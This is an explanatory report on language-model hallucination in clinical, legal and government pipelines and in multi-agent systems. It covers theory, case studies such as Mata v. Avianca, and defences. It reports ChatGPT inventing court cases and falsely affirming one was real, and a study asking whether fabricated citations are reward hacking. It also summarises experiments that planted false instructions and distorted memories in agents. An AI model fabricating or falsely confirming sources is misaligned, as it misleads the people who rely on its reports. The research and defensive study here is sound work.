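# Hallucination in high-stakes AI pipelines: checking, confidence scores, and flagging instead of silent editing

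## What hallucination is and why a pipeline makes it harder to catch

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false, or unsupported by the source the model should have relied on, but worded as confidently as a correct one. A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Likely words often form a true sentence, but the prediction does not require the sentence to be true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it did not know.

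An invented abbreviation does little harm, but an invented drug dose may do a great deal. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) list wrong dosages among potentially life-threatening errors and add that patients may lack the expertise to spot bad advice. Organisations also now link models so that one model's output becomes the next one's input. A false statement that enters such a chain early can reach the end in a different form, with its origin no longer visible.

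### Two kinds of hallucination

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, distinguishes faithfulness to a source document from accuracy about the world. Its example is a document that names the previous holder of an office. If someone asks who holds the office today, copying the name from the document is faithful but inaccurate, while naming the current holder is accurate but not supported by the document. Which answer counts as the error depends on the task, since a summary of the document should keep the old name but an answer to a voter should give the current one.

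A model's claim can fail by contradicting the facts or by lacking support in the source the model was given. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A claim lacks support when, for example, a model rewrites a clinical note and adds a symptom that the original does not contain. Kim and colleagues define medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates, which covers both.

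The literature uses several labels for this division, and they do not match exactly. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish "open-domain" hallucination, where a statement has no grounding in the training data, from "closed-domain" hallucination, where the model departs from a document it has been given. They see no statistical reason why closed-domain hallucination must occur, because anyone with the document can compare the output with it and discard what does not match. That is encouraging for a clinic or a law firm, where most work starts from a document, but it assumes that the checker has the right document and can compare the two reliably.

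### Why models state false things fluently

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text until the probabilities it assigns to sentences approximate their frequencies in that text. In post-training, they adjust it to be more useful and accurate. Researchers have found that each stage can lead the model to state falsehoods confidently.

The pretraining argument concerns facts that follow no rule. Kalai and Vempala give the example of what a named person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can derive from other facts and which may appear in only one post. Their proof uses the Good–Turing estimate, in which the share of facts that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the share of future cases that the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, about a fifth of the birthdays a reader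 would meet next are absent from it. A model that is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies, must then put roughly that much of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. Only one of 365 dates is right for each of these people, so a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues reaches a more general result by comparing writing with judging. Take a mixture of texts, half of them valid and half plausible errors picked at random, and sort them with the model's own probabilities: texts above a set threshold count as valid, the rest as errors. The model's rate of error when it writes then obeys

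error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong judgements) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid texts, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies at that threshold. The fraction is small wherever a question has many wrong answers and few right ones, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Spelling follows patterns, so judging it is easy and the formula demands few errors. Birthdays follow none, so judging unseen ones is close to guesswork, and the error rate has to be high even if the training text contains no mistakes.

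The theory fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear repeatedly in training text. Kalai and colleagues also report that later empirical work by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the link with one-off facts. The theory fits references to books and articles less well. Most publications appear in many places, so the theory gives no reason to expect invented ones, yet fabricated references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

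Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, have since removed the calibration condition. They show that any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will very likely hallucinate, and that more data alone does not prevent this. Their proof treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts like what someone ate for lunch or when they were born, but much less so for arithmetic or logic, where a model can work out new truths by rule.

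None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. As Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper, a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. They argue that post-training has failed to teach models to give that reply more often because of how developers score them. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could raise a model's score but not lower it.

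SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the scoring hides. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of its answers are wrong. When each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores higher, at about −5 per hundred questions compared with about −56 for o4-mini.

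The same paper tested a simple remedy on four leading models of 2025. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system withheld the answer if they did not. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points and a right one earns 1, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With the penalty stated, the remedy improved scores for all four models. They remained overconfident, though. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering. The paper concedes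 that people rarely state a penalty when they ask a real question, which limits the proposal in practice.

Whether rewards cause the behaviour is less settled. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve openly available versions of models from before and after post-training. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions, and asking only for a longer answer did not account for the whole effect. But the rise was not concentrated where fabrication is most tempting, as Naboulsi had predicted it would be. The models may simply have been following the request for citations, so the paper's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". For anyone who builds a pipeline, the cause may matter less than the effect,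 since people often add an instruction to "include sources" to try to make output more trustworthy.

### A wrong dose in a clinic

A pipeline is a chain or network of model calls and tools in which one step's output is another step's input. The point at which the output passes on is a handover. Imagine a clinic that runs four steps after each visit:

1. A speech model transcribes the conversation. It correctly records the doctor's decision to keep the patient's apixaban, a blood thinner, at 2.5 mg twice a day.
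2. A second model extracts the medicines into a list. Its entry is "apixaban 5 mg, twice daily".
3. A third model writes a summary of the visit and takes the medicines from the list.
4. A fourth model turns the summary into a letter, which asks the family doctor to continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily.

The second step has doubled the dose. The causes above may explain the mistake. The model is more likely to write 5 mg because it is the more usual dose, and the list's compulsory dose field leaves no room for "unclear", much like an exam that gives no marks for a blank. The result also looks ordinary, since apixaban tablets come in both strengths, and a pharmacist who saw only the letter would have little reason to question it.

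The error is easy to catch at the second step, because the source is still the transcript, and comparing the list with it shows that the dose should be 2.5. After the handover, the list becomes the source. The summary matches the list and the letter matches the summary, so a checker that compares each document with the one before it finds nothing wrong at either of the last two steps. Like the old office-holder's name, the claim is now faithful to its source but false. If the third model had written "full-dose apixaban" instead, there would be no number to compare.

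Repetition makes an error harder to catch. Someone who opens the patient's file finds the same dose in three documents and may take that as confirmation, even though all three trace back to one entry. Huang describes the same problem in systems that search for evidence, where several retrieved passages may come from a single article.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) find this pattern across research on agents, systems in which a model plans, calls tools and works through many steps. Each step builds on the outputs before it, so errors at different steps are not independent, and it is almost impossible to tell from the final text alone where things went wrong. A confidence score on the finished letter comes too late to be used at the step where the error occurred. The clinic lacks provenance, a record of where each claim came from and which steps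 changed it. With a link from "5 mg" back to the sentence in the transcript, even the last reader could find the mistake.

### Pass, flag, edit or stop

The pipeline could have a checker at the handover after the second step. A checker is any program, model or person that tests claims after a model has written them. It becomes a gate when its result changes what goes on to the next step. If the check casts doubt on the 5 mg, the system can pass the claim on unmarked. It can flag the claim, which leaves "5 mg" in place and attaches a mark, perhaps with the line from the transcript. It can edit the claim to "2.5 mg". Or it can stop and hold the list back until somebody resolves the doubt.

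If the checker is right, the edit looks best because it corrects the dose without making anyone wait. Huang similarly says that when an answer is correct except for one unsupported detail, a local revision preserves more of the useful work. But suppose the doctor first said 2.5 mg, then looked at the patient's blood results and raised the dose to 5 mg, and the checker found only the earlier sentence. The edit then creates the error it was meant to prevent. If the edit is silent, meaning the next reader sees no sign of a change, the correct dose also disappears from every later document. With a flag, somebody would spend a minute checking the transcript, and a stop would also delay the work.

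### How to count a checker's mistakes

The choice among the four therefore depends on how often the checker misses errors and how often it mistakes correct values for errors. Suppose it examines 1,000 doses, of which 20 are wrong. These figures are invented; real error rates vary widely by task.

| | Checker marks it | Checker lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose is wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
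| Dose is right | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the checker catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. A false alarm is a correct claim that the checker marks as wrong. It does this for 49 of the 980 correct doses, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Precision is the share of marked claims that are actually wrong, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

A checker with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate can still put three out of four marks on correct doses, because correct doses are so much more common than wrong ones. In a batch where 200 of the 1,000 doses are wrong, the same checker catches 160 errors and raises 40 false alarms, so its precision rises to 80%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors can therefore overstate the checker's precision on mostly correct text.

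These counts also show how automatic editing can add errors. Suppose the system changes every dose the checker marks, and corrects all the wrong ones among them. It fixes 16 errors but makes 49 correct doses wrong, so the batch goes from 20 wrong doses to 53. If the system flagged the same 65 doses instead, the original 20 errors would stay in the text, but 16 of them would be marked, and someone would have 65 entries to look up.

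## What has gone wrong in hospitals, courts and official reports

Hospitals, courts and governments have all let false output from language models into documents that people relied on. Some of the evidence comes from researchers who sample a model's output and count the errors, which gives an error rate. The rest comes from errors that somebody caught and made public, which don't give a rate but often show which checks failed.

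### Hospital records

Epic, which makes hospital record software, offers a tool called IP Insights that summarises a patient's record. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated it across seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they split 671 of its summaries into 40,452 small factual claims and ran an automated detector over them. The detector marked 11.79% of the claims as hallucinated, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

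That figure depends heavily on the detector. The researchers tested it against physicians' judgements on only five summaries, containing 295 claims, and the two agreed on 96.95% of them. They disagreed on nine claims, in a set where about 35 hallucinations would be expected. Assuming the other summaries were similar, the real rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, or nearer 15% if all nine were missed errors.

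The tool also used only 5.8% of a patient's notes on average, so a summary could match everything the tool had read and still contradict a note it hadn't. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning, so a doctor would need to check each new version.

Other medical studies report lower rates, though they count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of model-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged that 44% of these hallucinations could affect diagnosis or management. Omissions were more common, at 3.45%, and a checker that tests only the claims in a note will miss them.

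In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, evaluators found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses. The model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the note did not record hydration.

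*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a model that checked 213 prescriptions for possible problems. Reviewers judged 42 of its 101 flags to be hallucinations, including wrong dosing advice and drug interactions that the package insert does not mention, so its precision was 58% at best. When the researchers gave it reference information, it raised 94 flags, of which 10 were hallucinations. Eight of those 10 concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs.

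| Output | Unit counted | Number of units | Share with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital record summaries | Claim | 40,452 | 11.79% |
| Clinical notes | Sentence | 12,999 | 1.47% |
| Advice in primary care | Whole response | 1,469 | 3.4% |
| Prescription review, model alone | Prescription | 213 | 19.7% |
| Prescription review, with reference information | Prescription | 213 | 4.7% |

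The table does not rank the systems, because some rates are per response and others are per sentence. A response may contain dozens of claims, so a rate of 3.4% per response could mean a far lower rate per claim than 1.47% per sentence.

The evidence so far suggests that models trained on medical text hallucinate more than general models. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports that the median share of hallucination-free answers was 76.6% for general models and 51.3% for medical ones, although the two groups scored similarly on medical exam questions. One proposed explanation is that a model trained on a narrow set of clinical texts falls back on the patterns in them when a case is ambiguous. The comparison mostly covers question answering and report summaries, so it may not hold for tasks such as reconstructing scans. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on a medical hallucination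 test, where o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had better baseline results than older and medical models. Developers have since replaced those models.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a project in several Taiwanese hospitals where the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The team first told the model to add no new values, then required a nurse to confirm every note. They still considered the risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded numbers directly. They kept using it to pick out findings from radiology reports. The imaginary clinic could not display its dose directly so easily, because the dose starts out as speech.

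Most hospitals rely on doctors to catch errors in AI-written text. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a trial covering 384 discharges, in which physicians used AI-generated text in 57% of their final notes. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* covers a pilot on 100 admissions, in which residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones. Senior doctors who then read the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts than in the physicians' drafts, so the residents had evidently missed some errors. The hospital was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

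### Mata v. Avianca

In the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, invented court decisions got past several people who could have stopped them. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes in detail how this happened.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the treaty that governs international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted court decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. ChatGPT gave only general statements when he asked it to argue the point, but it invented cases when he asked it to "provide case law" and then "show me more cases". Naboulsi's experiments later found that asking for citations had the same effect.

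| Date in 2023 | Chance to catch the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the filing, reviewed it | He looked at style and grammar and read none of the cases |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases | LoDuca forwarded their reply unread, and Schwartz assumed the cases were hard to access |
| 11–12 April | Castel, who had also searched in vain, ordered copies of nine decisions | Schwartz compiled excerpts, several of them written by ChatGPT |
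| 25 April | LoDuca had to swear to the excerpts | He signed, although the affidavit stated that one case could not be found |
| 4 May | Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned | Schwartz admitted on 25 May that ChatGPT had made up the cases |

Looking up each citation would have been enough to catch the fake cases. Schwartz did search for the full text of one decision, *Varghese*, and could not find it. Castel could not tell whether this happened before the March filing or only before the April affidavit. Either way, the search revealed a problem, but Schwartz ignored the result and submitted the case.

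Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It answered that the case existed and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked this before relying on the cases. He later declared that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the answer, and Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. ChatGPT's answer could not have confirmed that the case was real at either time, because its only source was the model that had invented the case.

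ChatGPT's text of *Varghese* cited other decisions that do not exist, and its text of another case, *Petersen*, cited itself as precedent. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm included three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in their first brief, though they quickly caught the mistake. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

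### What the count of court cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. He does not try to track every fake citation.

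The total is therefore not a count of sanctions or lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, broke down the 1,492 US entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885, and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. In most of them, the court had not identified the AI tool.

The count is also not an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 US entries with some 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, which comes to one in 41,000. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who tested AI legal research tools directly and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in tools that search for legal sources before answering. Lawyers' checking, the many filings that involved no AI, and errors that nobody noticed each explain part of the gap between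 these figures, but the database does not show how much each contributes.

Langham (2026) counts 37 US entries in 2024 and 524 in 2025. Worldwide, Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. That is plausible, but the errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Looking up the case name won't reveal such errors if the case exists.

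Several entries in Charlotin's database show errors that arose after the original research. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a lawyer found relevant cases, entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight favourable arguments. According to the database, the result contained three fabricated cases. In another case, a plaintiff who had cited a fake decision got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more hallucinations. A Colombian court quashed an order because the judge who wrote it had relied on false quotations.

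Corrections can also go wrong, by removing the part of a brief that a reader could most easily check and leaving the legal claims in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off invented quotations in a brief but did not correct their misstatements of the law. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, as Vaquill recounts, an Oregon lawyer's side deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that had rested on them. The court called it a coverup.

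In the published version of one Tennessee judgment, an editor's note at the top warns that some citations are wrong or do not exist. The citations stay as written because they are part of the official record, but the publisher has removed their links.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, part of the welfare system. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's final report of July 2025 cited research that does not exist. Fortune (2025) reported that it also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, alerted the media.

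Letters later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show how the errors came to light and where they probably began. On 22 August the department forwarded a journalist's list to Deloitte. It included two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed she had never written them, although she had published blog posts with similar titles. It also included a real article cited under the wrong title and for a point that did not fit its argument.

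The department had approved AI tools for analysing computer code. In September, Deloitte told the finance department that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Those tasks come late in writing a report and look clerical, so a reviewer who had already approved the analysis may have seen little reason to recheck the footnotes. Searching a library catalogue for each title would have exposed the invented books before publication. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the firm's chief executive in Australia accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

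Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September with a letter that listed the kinds of change. The letter disclosed the approved use of AI on code but did not mention its use on citations. Deloitte sent marked-up copies separately, in an email headed "Not for distribution". Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, report that the new version quietly appeared on the department's website before a long weekend, with more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes deleted. Without the marked-up copy, someone who had relied on the July version would have had to compare the two line by line to find each change. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. It refunded just over A$97,000 (CFO Dive), about a fifth of the contract.

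### Why better models can still produce more errors

None of the medical or legal rates above comes from models released in late 2026. Charlotin's falling counts suggest improvement, but they cannot show how often current models answer wrongly or decline to answer. Those two rates need to be reported separately, because a model that answers more questions can make more errors even if a smaller share of its answers is wrong. For example, an older model that declines half of 1,000 questions and gets 10% of its 500 answers wrong makes 50 errors. A newer model that answers all 1,000 and gets 8% wrong makes 80.

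Longer documents have a similar effect. A summary with 20 claims and a 2% error rate contains 0.4 errors on average. If a better model halves the rate but writes 60 claims, the average rises to 0.6. If the errors are independent, about 45% of the longer summaries contain at least one error, compared with about 33% of the shorter ones. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower both percentages without changing the averages.

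The number of documents matters most. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) reports that staff at Epic's customers run Epic's chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025. Galen Growth points out that the 16 million is Epic's unaudited figure. If use triples while the error rate per summary halves, total errors still rise by half.

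## How a false claim spreads from one model to the next

The error counts so far treat each document separately. In a pipeline, one false claim can affect several documents, including some that never repeat it. How far the claim spreads depends on how readily each model accepts what earlier models wrote, and on whether that model has anything else to compare their output with.

### How a claim travels

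The simplest route is copying, which is how "apixaban 5 mg" got from the imaginary clinic's medicines list into the letter. Someone who knew about the mistake could find every copy by searching for "5 mg".

That search would miss a document that relies on the wrong dose without stating it. For example, another model in the clinic might schedule follow-up tests. Poor kidney function is one reason to prescribe the lower dose, so when the model reads the incorrect "5 mg", it infers that the patient's kidneys are healthy and books no blood test. The resulting schedule is wrong but doesn't mention the dose.

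A claim can also come to look more certain as it passes from one model to the next. A patient says, "I think penicillin gave me a rash once." The extraction step enters "penicillin" under allergies, and the letter states that the patient is allergic to penicillin. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for this process, in which an uncertain judgement becomes a well-formed object, such as a database entry, that later steps trust too much. Passing on a confidence score helps only partly. *LProp* (2026) points out that a score leaves out the alternatives, so the next model has little to go on if it needs to revise the judgement. The next model may also treat the score as stronger evidence than it is. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes later steps treating the result of one narrow check as ground truth.

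When several models read the same text, their agreement is no better evidence than the clinic's three matching documents were. If three models each independently get a dose wrong in 10% of cases, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases. If all three copy the dose from one list that is wrong in 10% of cases, they agree on a wrong dose about 10% of the time. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how such errors can build up over several rounds, as each model that repeats an unsupported claim gives the next one more apparent evidence for it.

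Some systems also store notes for later sessions. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traces how a stored error can return in later conversations, and finds that its persistence depends on the kind of memory. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted distorted facts in a model's memory. 80% of them remained at the end of the dialogue, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. Deleting the original entry may not solve the problem because, as *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out, a model may already have written new notes influenced by it, and those stay in memory until somebody removes them too.

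### Mentioning a claim and adopting it

A model that writes "the list gives 5 mg, but the transcript says 2.5 mg" repeats the false claim to correct it. A study that counts every appearance of "5 mg" would record this correction as spread.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier finding that had attributed a rise in measured hallucinations to one agent contaminating the others. In the experiment, three agents planned a trip together, and one had instructions that named the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554. But the scoring model had counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including reports of a teammate's mistake. Rodrigues then had three other models re-score the outputs. Of 50 outputs from agents that had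 seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to someone else, one gave the correct destination, and none asserted the wrong one.

The result may not hold elsewhere. The agents were told to flag discrepancies, an instruction many real pipelines don't include, and no human has yet checked the new labels. With agents built on a different model, 2 of 40 outputs asserted the wrong destination.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition of spread. An agent has adopted a claim if its output implies the claim or its conclusion depends on the claim. The clinic's follow-up schedule would count, although it never mentions a dose.

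### A model of how claims spread

Xie and colleagues describe the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists describe an infection. Their model has two rates. The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading a message from another agent that holds it. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, whether through correction, outside checking or forgetting. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

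sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The part before the plus sign covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The rest covers an agent that did not hold it but picked it up from at least one other. With β = 0.3, an agent that reads one holder of the claim has a 30% chance of adopting it, and an agent that reads two has a chance of 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

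While few agents hold the claim, the number of holders eventually changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. A is a table that records who reads whom, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly messages recirculate through the network. The claim grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when

βρ(A) > δ

This example uses five agents with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.5. In a full mesh, every agent reads the other four, so ρ is 4. In a two-way star, a central agent exchanges messages with four workers that do not read each other. A claim can pass from the centre to the workers and back in two rounds, which multiplies exposure by four. This is equivalent to doubling it each round, so ρ is 2. In a one-way chain, no message returns to an agent that has passed it on, so ρ is 0.

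| Network of five agents | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Growth factor | Agents holding the claim in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 48% |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 12% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |

The last column comes from running the full equation until its values settle. Lowering β to 0.2 would stop the claim from growing in the star, where βρ would fall to 0.4, but not in the mesh, where it would be 0.8. At β = 0.3, better recovery alone could not stop growth in the mesh, because βρ is 1.2 and δ cannot exceed 1.

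### Why an error can still reach the end of a chain

A pipeline can be unsafe even though the figure for the chain is zero. The threshold describes whether a claim keeps circulating, but the clinic's wrong dose has to pass through the chain only once to reach the family doctor. If each agent has one chance to adopt a claim from the agent before it, a claim that starts with the first of five agents must be adopted four times to reach the last. The chance of that is about 0.8% (0.3⁴) at β = 0.3 and about 72% at β = 0.92.

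Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a real five-agent chain and got 0.92, with a δ of only 0.005. After five rounds, an average of 92% of the agents carried the planted text, even though ρ was 0.

However, these fitted values are weak evidence of how models treat false claims, because the planted text was a random codeword. The researchers counted an agent as a carrier if its output contained the exact codeword. No agent had a reason to reject it, so a recovery rate near zero is unsurprising. The fitted β also varied with the network, from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain, so a developer could not measure it for a model in one network and reuse it in another. The researchers treat the threshold as a rough guide, not a calibrated prediction.

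In another experiment, researchers put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions in six widely used agent frameworks. In five frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the claim, and in the sixth, an average of 89% did. Several of the agent teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. However, developers train models to follow instructions, so an ordinary mistake in a message might spread less easily.

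In the two star-shaped frameworks, a claim planted with the coordinating agent reached every agent. When the researchers planted it with a worker instead, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The worked example shows why the starting point matters. One round after the centre of the star adopts a claim, the expected number of agents holding it is 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.7. One round after a worker adopts it, the expected number is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

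### Tracking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that inspects each message on its way to the next agent without changing the network. It splits the message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed and where they came from. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the system blocks the message and returns it to the agent that wrote it, along with the conflicting evidence. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts are treated as uncertain, and the operator can choose how many of them to verify.

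The researchers tested the defence on planted claims and compared it with a simpler method in which each agent reviewed its own output before sending it.

| Method | Tasks with an uninfected final result | Tokens per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 13,212 | 101 |
| Tag uncertain claims and pass them on | 89% | 20,789 | 150 |
| Verify uncertain claims from influential agents | 93% | 30,947 | 179 |
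| Verify all uncertain claims | 94% | 56,314 | 215 |

Tokens, the units of text that a model processes, largely determine the cost. Verifying all uncertain claims used 2.7 times as many tokens as tagging them, for a gain of five percentage points. Blocking was essential, because when the researchers kept detection but switched off blocking, only 3.1% of final results were uninfected, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all.

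The averages include some poor results. In the LangGraph framework, the tagging setting kept only 20% of results clean for one combination of task and planted claim, and 100% for another. The defence also depends on an accurate record. If the verification step wrongly confirmed the clinic's 5 mg, the system would later block the correct dose as a contradiction.

### A chain in which the hallucination score fell

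In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that hallucination decreased from the first agent in a chain to the last. They ran 500 chains on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Half the chains had two agents and half had three, and the agents were built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, though it should have risen if the later agents had simply replaced false claims with true ones.

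One possible explanation is that vague answers can get better scores. To calculate the score, the researchers split an answer into claims and measure how closely each resembles the nearest entry in a list of reference facts. They add a penalty for typical patterns of hallucination, combine the result with a language model's verdict, and average over the claims. Lower scores are better, so deleting a high-scoring claim improves the average. Suppose an answer has eight general claims that score 0.2 each and two specific ones that score 0.9 each, for an average of 0.34. Deleting the two specific claims lowers the average to 0.2, whether they were false or were true but missing from the reference list. Resemblance is also a weak test of exact values, because "apixaban 5 mg" and "apixaban 2.5 mg" are almost the same text.

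Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from each agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False and preserved | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| False and amplified | 7.3% |
| True, but distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Transformed | 1.6% |

Correction is the largest group, so vagueness cannot explain the whole fall. But weakening and deletion together make up 30.8%, nearly as much, and the paper links deletion and overcorrection to the loss of accuracy. A single agent that answered without revision had an accuracy of 0.792, higher than the three-agent chain, and a model with retrieved documents reached 0.815. Losing some detail may be acceptable in a general overview of photosynthesis, but a medicines list is useless without it.

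The choice of models also explains part of the fall. Each model's average matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main runs and LLaMA always came third. In a separate comparison of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, while chains that ended with LLaMA, after both GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V3, had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.42 when it came first, so revising an earlier answer seems to lower the score even for the same model.

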